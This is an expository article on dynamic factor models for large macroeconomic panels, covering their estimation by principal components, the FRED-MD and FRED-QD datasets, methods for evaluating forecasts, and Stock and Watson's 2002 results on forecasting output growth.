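# Dynamic factor models for large macroeconomic panels and their record in forecasting output growth

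## What a dynamic factor model is and how its forecasts are tested

A dynamic factor model is a statistical model of many time series. It attributes their joint movement to a few unobserved series, called factors, and the rest of each series' movement to a component specific to that series. Economists at central banks and statistical institutes use these models to track the economy and forecast output growth. The data form a panel, which is a set of N series that all cover the same T months or quarters.

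Dynamic factor models are designed for forecasting with many series and a short historical record. Statistical agencies publish hundreds of series that might bear on next year's growth, but most don't go back very far. FRED-QD, a standard American panel, has 248 quarterly series, most of them starting in 1959, which gave 242 quarters of data by the middle of 2019. A least-squares regression of GDP growth on all 248 series would have more coefficients than observations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients could fit the past perfectly.

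Even with the list cut to 100 predictors, least squares can still forecast poorly. Suppose the predictors are independent normal draws with no connection to growth, and the forecaster has 200 observations. On average, least squares will halve the squared error inside the sample, because every coefficient fits some chance variation, and roughly double the squared error of new forecasts. Modelling the series as a system is harder still. In a first-order vector autoregression (VAR), each series depends on the previous value of every series. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, count 610 parameters in such a system with 20 series and 15,050 with 100.

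If a few factors drive most of the panel, the forecaster can estimate those few and regress growth on them instead.

### Origins

The economic idea behind dynamic factor models is older than the statistics. *Dynamic Factor Models* (Doz and Fuleky, 2019) traces it to Burns and Mitchell, who in 1946 described the business cycle as a pattern in which many parts of the economy expand more or less together and later contract together. Burns and Mitchell also used the diffusion index, which scores each series in a group 100 if it rose, 0 if it fell and 50 if it did not move, then combines the scores. The index was a crude way to extract a common signal, and Broida found in 1955 that such indexes often signalled turning points that never came (McCracken and Ng, 2015, *FRED-MD*).

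The statistical model came from psychology, where Spearman proposed in 1904 that an unobserved general ability accounts for the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. His model treats the observations as independent draws, which may be reasonable for different people but not for successive quarters. Geweke (1977), in *The dynamic factor analysis of economic timeseries models*, removed that restriction by giving the factors their own dynamics and letting them act on the observed series with a lag. The work came out of a doctoral thesis under Christopher Sims. In the same year, Sargent and Sims (1977), in *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic Theory*, applied the approach to American data. According to Stock and Watson (2005), in *Implications of Dynamic Factor Models for VAR Analysis*, two factors could explain 80% or more of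 the variance of the main variables in Sargent and Sims's small system, including unemployment, industrial production growth and wholesale price inflation. One factor was associated mainly with the real variables and the other with prices. These results describe how well the model fits past data, and a model that fits well may still forecast poorly.

An early real-time application of a dynamic factor model was a monthly index that the National Bureau of Economic Research released from May 1989 to December 2003. Stock and Watson built the index as the single factor behind employment, industrial production, sales, and personal income less transfers. They estimated it with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates the estimate of an unobserved factor as each new figure arrives. Stock and Watson (2016), in *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, report that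 the index and a companion recession model detected the 1990 recession as it happened. However, the index and its companion leading index did not forecast that recession six months ahead.

Most models of this period had only a handful of series because maximum likelihood estimation was too laborious with more. Quah and Sargent's 1993 model, which had 60 series, was the exception.

### The model

For series i at date t, the model is

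$$X_{it} = \lambda_i(L) f_t + e_{it}.$$

Here $f_t$ is a vector of q dynamic factors. The lag operator L shifts a series back one period, so that $Lf_t = f_{t-1}$. The loading $\lambda_i(L) = \lambda_{i0} + \lambda_{i1}L + \dots + \lambda_{ip}L^p$ gives the response of series i to the factors' current values and their values in the previous p periods. The term $\lambda_i(L)f_t$ is the common component of the series. The remainder, $e_{it}$, is the idiosyncratic component, which reflects disturbances such as a strike in one industry, a change in one tax or an error in one survey.

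Two more equations make the model dynamic. The factors follow a vector autoregression, $f_t = \Psi(L)f_{t-1} + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the part of the current factors that cannot be predicted from their past values. Each idiosyncratic component can follow its own small autoregression, $e_{it} = \delta_i(L)e_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}$. The model assumes that the factors and the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated at all leads and lags.

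Lagged factors are awkward to estimate, but one can get rid of the lags by relabelling. Take one dynamic factor that acts on every series at once and again a period later:

$$X_{it} = \lambda_{i0}f_t + \lambda_{i1}f_{t-1} + e_{it}.$$

Now define $F_t = (f_t, f_{t-1})'$ and $\Lambda_i = (\lambda_{i0}, \lambda_{i1})$. The equation becomes $X_{it} = \Lambda_i F_t + e_{it}$, and for all N series together

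$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t.$$

This is the static form, and the r entries of $F_t$ are the static factors. With q dynamic factors and p lags, full stacking gives r = q(1 + p). "Static" describes only how the factors enter the equation for X, and the factors still move over time. In the example, the second entry of $F_t$ is last period's first entry, so it is perfectly predictable. Stock and Watson note that estimates of r and q from macroeconomic data are often close, and some researchers set them equal.

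What the model implies for forecasting is easiest to see with one factor and no lagged loadings. Let $f_{t+1} = \psi f_t + \eta_{t+1}$ and $e_{i,t+1} = \delta_i e_{it} + \nu_{i,t+1}$. Since $e_{it} = X_{it} - \lambda_i f_t$, the best linear forecast of the next value is

$$\lambda_i(\psi - \delta_i) f_t + \delta_i X_{it}.$$

So the forecaster needs only the factor and the series' own current value, not the other N − 1 series. This is the rationale for the factor-augmented autoregression, which adds estimated factors to a series' own past as predictors. If the factor and the idiosyncratic component are equally persistent ($\psi = \delta_i$), the factor drops out of the formula, and a plain autoregression is the best forecast even though the factor model is true.

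That result requires the exact factor model, in which the idiosyncratic components of different series are uncorrelated at all dates. This is unlikely to hold exactly in a panel of 200 series, because two figures from one survey can share a sampling error, and two branches of one industry can share a shock that doesn't affect other industries. Chamberlain and Rothschild, working on financial data in 1983, therefore proposed the approximate factor model, which allows weak correlation among the idiosyncratic components.

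"Weak" is defined here using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of X, which measure how much variance the panel has along its main directions of joint movement. As the number of series N grows, the r largest eigenvalues must grow without bound while all the others stay bounded. A factor must therefore keep affecting new series as the panel expands, while a local disturbance must not. As a result, the data can no longer separate the common part from the rest with a fixed number of series, but only in the limit as N becomes large.

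Stock and Watson tested the restrictions of the exact model on 132 monthly American series for 1959–2003. They rejected many of the restrictions, but almost all the rejections came from coefficients that were statistically distinguishable from zero yet too small to matter economically. This is roughly what we would expect if the approximate model describes the data reasonably well.

Even in the limit, the factors themselves remain partly arbitrary. For any invertible r × r matrix Q,

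$$\Lambda F_t = (\Lambda Q^{-1})(Q F_t),$$

so the data cannot distinguish the factors $F_t$ from the recombined factors $QF_t$. Suppose a series equals $a f_{1t} + b f_{2t}$. It also equals $\tfrac{a+b}{2}(f_{1t}+f_{2t}) + \tfrac{a-b}{2}(f_{1t}-f_{2t})$, with the sum and the difference as the two factors. Econometricians call this indeterminacy "rotation". It does no harm to a forecast, because a regression on either pair gives the same fitted values. It does mean that a name such as "the real activity factor" is an interpretation that depends on the normalisation.

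### Recovering a factor by averaging

It may seem odd that one can estimate something nobody observes, and do it better by adding more noisy series. The simplest case has one factor and loadings of 1, so that $X_{it} = f_t + e_{it}$, with an error variance of 4 for each series. The average over the N series at date t is

$$\bar X_t = f_t + \bar e_t.$$

If the errors are independent, the variance of $\bar e_t$ is 4/N, which is 0.4 with 10 series and 0.04 with 100. Adding series therefore brings the average closer to the factor at each date, without requiring a long history.

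Now let every pair of errors have covariance 0.5. The variance of the average error becomes

$$\frac{4}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\times 0.5 = 0.5 + \frac{3.5}{N},$$

which never falls below 0.5, however many series the forecaster collects. The reason is that one can write each error as $e_{it} = g_t + v_{it}$, where $g_t$ has variance 0.5 and is the same for all series. Averaging removes $v_{it}$ and keeps $g_t$. But a component that reaches every series is a factor, whatever the modeller calls it, so the average has recovered $f_t + g_t$.

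Correlation confined to small groups of series is much less of a problem. If the series come in groups of five, with covariance 0.5 inside a group and none between groups, the variance of the average error is 6/N.

| Errors, each with variance 4 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Covariance 0.5 within groups of five | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Covariance 0.5 between every pair | 0.85 | 0.535 | 0.5035 |

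The eigenvalue condition classifies these cases correctly. When errors covary only within groups of five, the largest eigenvalue of the error covariance matrix is 6 for any number of groups. It rises to 3.5 + 0.5N when every pair of errors covaries, and so grows without bound as N increases.

Adding more dates does not make up for having too few series. Barigozzi and Hallin show that as the number of dates T grows with the number of series N fixed, the estimated loadings converge to the true ones but the estimated factor does not, because the average error across series at each date does not shrink. They call the gain from a large N the "blessing of dimensionality".

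In real panels, a plain average can lose information about a factor because loadings of opposite sign could cancel, as when unemployment rises while output falls. A single average also cannot capture several factors. Forecasters can instead take several averages, each weighting the series by their loadings on one factor. The loadings are unknown, but principal components, the weighted averages of the standardised series that explain the most variance in the panel, estimate these weights from the data.

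Stock and Watson extracted a single factor from 58 quarterly US series on real activity, leaving out GDP and the other broad aggregates. After removing slow trends, they found that this factor accounted for 73% of the variance of four-quarter growth in GDP and 92% in employment. That is a remarkable fit for such a crude method, but it is a fit to growth in the same quarters, so it doesn't show how well the factor forecasts. The data available in July 1990, for example, could not reflect Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the following month.

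### Preparing the panel

The series must first be transformed where necessary, because the theory assumes stationary data, roughly meaning data whose mean, variance and correlations over time do not change. Most economic series grow, and two unrelated growing series will look closely related. The usual solution is to take logarithms, differences or both. In McCracken and Ng's monthly panel, industrial production enters as the change in its logarithm, which is approximately its monthly growth rate. The unemployment rate enters as a simple change and housing starts as a logarithm. The logarithm of the M2 money stock is differenced twice, and interest-rate spreads are left unchanged.

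These choices involve judgment and affect the forecasts. In *FRED-QD*, McCracken and Ng (2021) compared the customary transformations with ones based on formal tests for trends. Factors from the customary versions usually forecast real and financial series better but prices worse. Differencing can also discard information. Two interest rates may each wander while the spread between them stays stable, and that spread can be informative. Including the spread as a separate series preserves this information.

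The last step is to standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a series could dominate the factors just because of its units. McCracken and Ng also treat any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median as missing. They first fill each gap with the series' mean. They then estimate the factors, replace the filled-in value with the one those factors imply, and repeat these two steps until the estimates settle.

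Researchers used to assemble such panels by hand, often from subscription databases whose licences forbade sharing. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis provides free replacements, the monthly FRED-MD and the quarterly FRED-QD. FRED-MD began with 134 series going back to January 1959. Eight factors explain 47.6% of the total variation in the panel, and the first explains 15.9%, but these shares vary widely across series. The first factor explains 73% of the variation in total nonfarm employment, while in 22 series the idiosyncratic component accounts for 90% of the variation.

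FRED-MD is monthly, so it leaves out GDP, which is quarterly. FRED-QD includes GDP, and its 248 series fall into 14 groups, from the national accounts to household balance sheets. Both lists change over time. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis removed seven purchasing-manager survey series from FRED-MD in June 2016, according to its log of changes. By April 2026 the official files held 126 monthly and 245 quarterly series, according to *FRED-MD* (2026) and *FRED-QD* (2026), two documentation pages for macroforecast, a third-party forecasting package.

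The most recent rows are incomplete because agencies publish with different delays, a pattern called the ragged edge. The July 2019 edition of FRED-QD lacked 41 second-quarter values, the August edition lacked 18, and the September edition had them all. After the government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19, the January 2019 edition lacked 87 values for the fourth quarter of 2018, about twice the normal number.

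### The benchmark and the forecasts

Judging a forecast requires a target and a rival. For quarterly GDP and a horizon of h quarters, the usual target is average annualised growth,

$$y^h_{t+h} = \frac{400}{h}\ln\left(\frac{GDP_{t+h}}{GDP_t}\right).$$

The usual rival is an autoregression, AR(p), which forecasts growth from its own last p values. It is cheap and surprisingly hard to beat by much. There are two ways to use it beyond one step ahead. The direct method runs a separate regression for each horizon, with today's and earlier growth as predictors:

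$$y^h_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_{h,j}\,y_{t+1-j} + \varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

The iterated method estimates only the one-step equation, then feeds each forecast back in to produce the next. If an AR(1) has a coefficient of 0.3 and growth is now 2 percentage points above its mean, the iterated forecasts are 0.6 points above the mean one quarter ahead, 0.18 two quarters ahead, and 0.016 four quarters ahead. The benchmark's forecasts for distant quarters are therefore close to the historical average. Iteration uses the data more efficiently if the one-step equation is right, while a direct regression is less affected by mistakes in that equation but gives noisier estimates.

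Factor forecasts can also be direct or iterated. A direct forecast adds the estimated factors $\hat F_t$, and possibly their lags, to the direct regression. An iterated forecast uses the factors' own equation to predict their future values, then converts those into a prediction of the target. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies* (2025), a paper on Thailand, uses the iterated kind.

A pseudo out-of-sample test forecasts past growth using only data from quarters up to the forecast date. If the test starts in the first quarter of 1985 with a horizon of h = 4 quarters, the researcher discards everything after that quarter, then standardises the panel and estimates the factors and the regression. The last usable observation pairs predictors from the first quarter of 1984 with growth over the following year. The researcher forecasts growth to the first quarter of 1986, stores the error,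 moves on one quarter and repeats the process. Recursive estimation keeps all the earlier data, so the sample grows. Rolling estimation drops the oldest quarter each time to keep the sample the same length, which adapts faster when the economy changes but leaves fewer observations.

These tests are called "pseudo" because they usually use today's revised data, which no forecaster had at the time. The test's design can also rely on hindsight. McCracken and Ng, for example, chose their lag lengths once, using data up to 2003, and applied them to forecasts starting in 1970. A stricter test uses real-time data, the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast, which requires archived editions of the whole panel. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis offers these on its *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* download page, from August 1999 for the monthly panel and from May 2018 for the quarterly one.

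### Measuring and testing accuracy

Papers usually summarise forecast accuracy with the mean squared forecast error (MSE). A model's relative MSE is its MSE divided by the benchmark's, and a value below 1 means the model was more accurate. Some papers instead report the relative RMSE, which is the square root of the relative MSE, and readers who confuse the two will misjudge the gains. A relative MSE of 0.57 is a relative RMSE of about 0.75, so the mean squared error is 43% lower and the typical error is about 25% smaller. When the ratios are near 1, the percentage reduction in MSE is about twice the reduction in RMSE, so a relative MSE of 0.90 is a relative RMSE of about 0.95.

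Squaring the errors also gives great weight to a few bad quarters. If a forecast misses by 1 point in 39 quarters and by 8 points in the fortieth, that one quarter accounts for 62% of the MSE.

McCracken and Ng's own experiment gives a sense of how much a factor usually changes forecast accuracy. They forecast monthly industrial production with recursive estimation on revised data, and compared an autoregression with the same autoregression plus the first FRED-MD factor. Over 1970–2014, the MSE with the factor relative to that without it was 0.88 at one month, 0.95 at six and 0.93 at twelve. For employment at twelve months, the ratio was much lower, at 0.63. For core consumer prices after 1990, adding the factor made twelve-month forecasts much worse, with a ratio of 1.79.

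Whether a ratio such as 0.93 reflects more than luck is a separate matter. The standard tool is the test of Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. For each forecast date, take the benchmark's squared error minus the model's and call the difference $d_t$. Over P forecasts the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / P}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat V$ an estimate of its long-run variance, which allows for correlation between neighbouring dates. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic.

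The correlation matters because year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap. Two successive targets share three of their four quarters, so one surprise causes errors in several forecasts in a row. Sixty such forecasts contain much less information than sixty independent ones. In small samples the estimate $\hat V$ can even be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found this to be a frequent problem at longer horizons.

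In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold complains that people use the test to compare models when it was meant to compare forecasts. He argues that full-sample methods compare models better, but allows that pseudo out-of-sample exercises may teach something about how methods performed historically, which is what matters for a forecasting record.

In nearly every comparison of a factor model with an autoregression, the factor-augmented autoregression contains the plain one as the special case in which the factors' coefficients are zero. If they truly are zero, the two forecasts differ only through estimation error, and the larger model tends to do slightly worse because it has more to estimate. The normal approximation then fails. At short horizons the ordinary test rejects too rarely, according to a post by one of McCracken's co-authors on Estima's *DMARIANO*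 software forum, so a rejection in favour of the larger model is good evidence for it. The same post recommends a bootstrap, which finds the critical values by simulation, as more accurate.

McCracken and Ng used a bootstrap of this kind. For industrial production over 1970–2014, the gain from the first factor was significant at the 5% level at all three horizons, including six months, where the ratio was 0.95. Over 2008–2014 the twelve-month ratio was lower, at 0.90, but the gain was not significant because seven years of overlapping forecasts were too few to distinguish it from chance.

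## Stock and Watson's 2002 forecasts from principal components

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, published in April 2002, Stock and Watson compressed up to 215 monthly American series into a few principal components and used them to forecast real activity and prices. In December they published the theory in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, which proved that as the numbers of series and dates grow, such forecasts approach those a forecaster could make by observing the factors directly. They had already tried the method on 224 series in a 1998 working paper, *Diffusion Indexes*, whose title refers to Burns and Mitchell's indexes.

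### Estimating the factors

Take a panel of standardised series with no gaps, and suppose that r static factors drive it. Stock and Watson choose the factors and loadings together to minimise the average squared part of the panel that they leave unexplained:

$$V(F,\Lambda)=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(X_{it}-\Lambda_i F_t\right)^2.$$

Estimating a factor model resembles a regression in which both the regressors (the factors) and the coefficients (the loadings) are unknown. A forecaster who knew the loadings could estimate each date's factors by regressing the N values at that date on the loadings, and one who knew the factors could estimate each series' loadings by regressing that series on the factors over time. Bai and Ng (2020), in *Simpler Proofs for Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, note that alternating between these two regressions until the estimates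 converge gives the principal components.

There is also a direct solution. Because rescaling or rotating the factors doesn't change the fit, one can impose $\Lambda'\Lambda/N = I_r$. The regression at each date then reduces to

$$\hat F_t=\frac{1}{N}\Lambda'X_t,$$

which is just a set of r weighted averages of that month's data. Putting this back into the objective gives

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\left[\mathrm{tr}(S)-\frac{1}{N}\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda'S\Lambda)\right],\qquad S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_tX_t'.$$

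Here S is the panel's sample covariance matrix, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term doesn't depend on the loadings, so the task is to maximize the second.

The loadings that minimise the unexplained variance V come from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S. An eigenvector of S is a set of weights v that satisfies $Sv=\mu v$ for some number μ, its eigenvalue. If the squared weights sum to 1, μ is the variance of the weighted sum $v'X_t$. The best loadings are the eigenvectors with the r largest eigenvalues, multiplied by √N, and V is then the sum of the other eigenvalues divided by N. In a standardised panel the eigenvalues add up to N, so factor j explains a share $\mu_j/N$ of the total variance.

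If the panel has more series than dates, the T × T matrix of products between dates gives equivalent factors with less computation. This was useful for the earliest forecasts, since the data up to January 1970 covered only 133 months.

The method relies on the static form of the model, in which the factors affect the observed series with a finite number of lags. Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Reichlin avoid that restriction by estimating the factors in the frequency domain.

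### Why more series separate the factor from the noise

Suppose that every pair of standardised series has a correlation of 0.3. Akama (2022), in *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population*, writes normal data of this kind as a one-factor model:

$$X_{it}=\sqrt{0.3}\,f_t+\sqrt{0.7}\,e_{it},$$

where the factor and the errors are independent and have variance 1. The correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal and 0.3 everywhere else. Multiply it by a column of ones, and every entry of the result is 1 + 0.3(N − 1). Equal weights are therefore an eigenvector, and this sum is its eigenvalue. Now multiply the matrix by weights that sum to zero, such as 1 on one series and −1 on another. The common 0.3 cancels, and the result is 0.7 times the original weights. So the other N − 1 eigenvalues all equal 0.7.

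The first principal component is thus a rescaled plain average of the N series. The factor contributes 0.3 to the variance of this average and noise contributes 0.7/N, so the average's squared correlation with the true factor is 0.3N/(0.3N + 0.7).

| Number of series | Largest eigenvalue | Every other eigenvalue | Squared correlation of first component with factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
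| 100 | 30.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 300.7 | 0.7 | 0.998 |

The share of variance that the first component explains falls from 37% with 10 series to 30.7% with 100. But the factor's eigenvalue separates more clearly from the rest as series are added, which is why the component contains so little noise when N is large.

The table uses the true correlations, but a forecaster has to estimate them from T dates, and sampling error spreads out the small eigenvalues. Akama's results imply that in large panels of N series the largest of these is near $0.7(1+\sqrt{N/T})^2$. For 100 series and 100 dates this is 2.8, four times the true value but far below the factor's eigenvalue of 30.7. With 400 dates it drops to about 1.6. More dates reduce the spread and more series raise the factor's eigenvalue, and neither number has to be many times larger than the other for the factor to stand out.

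The growth of that top eigenvalue is essential. *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (Cai, Han and Pan, 2017) cites a result of Paul's on what happens without it, for a model in which the noise eigenvalues equal 1 and N/T approaches a constant γ below 1. If the largest true eigenvalue is no more than $1+\sqrt{\gamma}$, the estimated eigenvector ends up at right angles to the true one, which makes it useless. Above that threshold, it contains some information, but its error disappears only if the eigenvalue grows without bound.

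### What the consistency theorem assumes

Stock and Watson's theorem covers more realistic panels, with several factors, unequal loadings and correlated errors. Stock and Watson prove that as N and T both grow, each estimated factor converges at each date to the true one, apart from its sign. The result holds however fast N grows relative to T.

The theorem first requires every factor to affect the panel as a whole. $\Lambda'\Lambda/N$ must approach the identity matrix, so the sum of squared loadings on each factor grows in proportion to N. The factors must also have stable variances, which excludes trending factors, and the variances must differ so that the factors can be distinguished from one another.

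Next come limits on the idiosyncratic components. If $\tau_{ij}$ is the covariance between the errors of series i and j at a given date, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|\tau_{ij}|$$

must stay bounded as N grows. Like the eigenvalue condition, this allows correlation within small groups of series but not a covariance shared by every pair. The errors may be correlated over time, within similar limits, and need not be normal.

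If the forecasting regression would also work with the true factors, the forecast from estimated factors converges to the forecast from true ones. Estimating too many factors does not spoil the estimates of the real ones. The loadings can drift over time, provided the drift is small and mostly unrelated across series. A change in the economy that altered most loadings at once would violate this condition, and such changes are a concern in a sample that covers four decades.

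In 2020, Bai and Ng proved that the average squared error of the estimated factors shrinks in proportion to 1/N or 1/T, whichever is larger. Their 2021 paper, *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, improved the 1/T term to 1/T², so a short history adds less error than the earlier result suggested.

The same article relaxes what is probably the least plausible assumption for macroeconomic data, that every factor affects a fixed share of the series. A housing factor might affect mainly housing series. Suppose the sum of squared loadings on a factor grows like $N^a$, where a = 1 is the standard case. A factor that affects 10 series out of 100 and 100 out of 10,000 has a = 1/2. Bai and Ng find that if T grows faster than $N^{1-a}$, principal components still recover the space spanned by the factors for any a above zero, but more slowly. Onatski showed in 2012 that the estimates are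 inconsistent at a = 0.

Researchers disagree to some extent about the range between these extremes. *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* (2024) cites Freyaldenhoven for the view that principal components recover only factors whose eigenvalues grow at least as fast as √N. Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, prove consistency for any a between 0 and 1, but under conditions on the dependence in the noise. A forecaster with one panel of 215 series can't observe how an eigenvalue would grow in a larger one, so it is hard to know which result applies.

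Stock and Watson also ran simulations of the method in finite panels. They measured how close its forecasts came to those from the true factors, with 1 meaning identical. In a simple model with five factors, the score was 0.93 for 100 series and 100 dates, but 0.65 for 50 series and 25 dates. Moderate correlation among the errors made almost no difference, nor did irrelevant series that made up a quarter of a large panel. Highly persistent factors lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.80 with 250 series and 100 dates. When the simulations combined persistent factors, lags, drifting loadings, correlated errors and irrelevant series, the score fell to 0.57, even with the correct number of factors. Real macroeconomic panels plausibly have all of these complications to some degree.

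### Filling missing values

The eigenvector calculation needs a value for every series at every date, and only 149 of the 215 series had a complete record. Some of the others started late or ended early. Some had outliers, which Stock and Watson treated as missing. With gaps, the natural objective counts only the observed values:

$$V^{\dagger}(F,\Lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}I_{it}\left(X_{it}-\Lambda_iF_t\right)^2,$$

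where $I_{it}$ is 1 if the value exists and 0 if not. A single eigenvector calculation can no longer find the minimum. Stock and Watson use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, the iterative routine that McCracken and Ng later adopted for FRED-MD. Stock and Watson's version can start from the factors of the complete series instead of filling the gaps with means. Each round then fills the gaps with the values the model implies, $\hat\Lambda_i\hat F_t$, and re-estimates the factors and loadings from the filled panel.

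Each round of filling in missing values and re-estimating the factors fits the observed data at least as well as the round before. The filled values equal the current estimates, so they add nothing to the sum of squared residuals. The next principal components minimise that sum over the whole filled panel, so the total cannot rise, and the part from the observed data cannot exceed the total.

The same routine can combine monthly and quarterly data. Suppose a published quarterly figure of 2.6 is the average of three unobserved months, and the factors imply monthly values of 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. The routine adds 0.6 to each month, giving 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6, so that the average matches the published figure. Stock and Watson give the formulas for this but did not need them in their experiment, because all their series were monthly.

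According to *Constructing High Frequency Economic Indicators by Imputation* (2023), the routine assumes that data are missing at random, so that whether a value is missing does not depend on what it would have been. This may well hold for a series that starts in 1967 because an agency began collecting it then, but it does not hold for values that the researcher deletes for being extreme. In simulations in *Matrix Completion, Counterfactuals, and Factor Analysis of Missing Data* (2019), an EM routine of this type did better on raw data than on standardised data, possibly because the means and standard deviations of series with few observations are poorly estimated.

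### The forecasting equation

The second stage is an ordinary regression. For industrial production (IP), the target is average growth over the next h months at an annual rate, and the predictor from the series' own past is monthly growth at an annual rate:

$$y^h_{t+h}=\frac{1200}{h}\ln\left(\frac{IP_{t+h}}{IP_t}\right),\qquad y_t=1200\ln\left(\frac{IP_t}{IP_{t-1}}\right).$$

The diffusion-index forecast made at date T is

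$$\hat y^h_{T+h|T}=\hat\alpha_h+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat\beta_{hj}'\hat F_{T-j+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\hat\gamma_{hj}\,y_{T-j+1}.$$

Stock and Watson used a direct forecast instead of iterating a vector autoregression for the factors because the autoregression would have required many more parameters.

Stock and Watson tried three versions of the forecasting equation. The most general uses one to four factors, each with its current value and up to two monthly lags, plus up to six months of the target's own growth. The second uses up to twelve factors, but only their current values, along with own growth. The third also drops own growth. They chose the exact specification of each version using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against a penalty for each additional coefficient. The benchmark autoregression omits the factors and uses zero to six lags, also chosen by the BIC.

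### The experiment

The 215 series run from January 1959 to December 1998 and cover 14 categories, including output, employment, housing, orders, interest rates, money and prices. The four real targets are industrial production, real personal income less transfers, real manufacturing and trade sales, and nonagricultural employment. Industrial production is the closest of these to output growth, since GDP is quarterly and therefore not a target.

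Stock and Watson made their first forecast as of January 1970. For the 12-month horizon, the regression paired predictors from January 1960 to January 1969 with growth over the following year, which gave 109 observations. They re-estimated the model recursively and reselected it each month, ending with forecasts for December 1998. The panel had fewer than 215 series at the start because more than twenty begin after January 1970, and those on merchandise trade begin only in 1986.

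The table gives the relative MSE of the most general version against the autoregression, with standard errors in brackets.

| Target | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.27) | 0.57 (0.24) |
| Personal income less transfers | 0.77 (0.12) | 0.77 (0.14) | 0.70 (0.20) |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.63 (0.18) | 0.48 (0.25) | 0.66 (0.18) |
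| Nonagricultural employment | 0.94 (0.16) | 0.91 (0.13) | 0.82 (0.15) |

All twelve ratios are below 1. For industrial production at 12 months, the autoregression had a root mean squared error of 4.9 percentage points. With a mean squared error ratio of 0.57, the factor forecast had a root mean squared error of about 3.7 points, which is a large improvement but still a sizeable typical error for growth over one year.

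Stock and Watson also tested a three-variable VAR and a model with 11 leading indicators, such as housing permits and interest-rate spreads. The VAR's MSE was never more than 3% below the autoregression's. At six months, the leading indicators matched the factors for industrial production, with an MSE ratio to the autoregression of 0.70, and clearly beat them for employment, with a ratio of 0.75. At 12 months their ratio for industrial production was 0.86, and at 24 months they did worse than the autoregression for all four targets. Stock and Watson think these results overstate how well the leading indicators forecast, since they had chosen the list partly for its performance over the preceding two decades.

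Including the incomplete series seems to have justified using the EM routine, at least for output. Using only the 149 complete series raised the 12-month ratio for industrial production from 0.57 to 0.67, though it slightly improved the employment ratio, from 0.91 to 0.88. Adding a lag of every complete series to the panel before extracting the factors did not generally improve the forecasts.

### Two factors did most of the work

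Stock and Watson also fixed the number of factors instead of letting the BIC choose it. These are the relative MSEs at 12 months, using current factors and the target's own past growth:

| Number of factors | Industrial production | Personal income | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

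One factor gave essentially no gain, and adding a second brought most of the improvement for every target. Industrial production followed a similar pattern in the December article, which used the 149 complete series and no past growth. The ratio was 0.94 with one factor, 0.62 with two and 0.55 with three. The main exception is industrial production at 24 months, where the ratio was 0.76 with two factors and 0.58 with three.

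The content of the factors suggests an explanation. The first is mostly related to output and employment, and the second to interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. A forecast of industrial production from the first factor alone, without past growth, had a ratio of 1.03, so the factor was about as informative as the series' own history. Adding it to that history probably duplicated information and reduced precision somewhat. The second factor contained information that the history did not. This interpretation is tentative because the data do not identify individual factors without a normalisation.

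The second factor was much more useful for forecasting than the first, although it explains only 8.5% of the variance of the 215 series and the first explains 13.7%. Principal components analysis ranks factors by how much of the panel's variance they explain, without using the target, the variable being forecast. Shrinkage methods instead keep all the predictors and use the target to weight them. The first six factors explain 39% of the panel's variance, and twelve explain 53%. Six factors therefore leave most of the movement in a typical monthly series unexplained, but this doesn't prevent good forecasts if the unexplained movement is mainly noise specific to that series.

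Using a small, fixed number of factors also avoided some of the accuracy lost through selection. For employment at 12 months, letting the BIC choose among up to twelve current factors gave a ratio of 0.99, while using two gave 0.77. Forecasters in 1970 could not have known that two was a good number, so the fixed-factor results benefit from hindsight. The factors were less dominant for inflation. The most general version beat all its rivals in only 6 of 12 cases, and factor forecasts that left out past inflation did worse than the autoregression.

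### How strong the evidence is

The standard errors are large. The headline ratio of 0.57 is only 1.6 standard errors below 1, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 1.10. Of the twelve ratios for the most general version, only those for sales at 6 and 12 months are more than 1.96 standard errors below 1. Overlap between forecasts is an important reason the standard errors are so large. The 336 forecasts at the 12-month horizon cover only 28 separate years.

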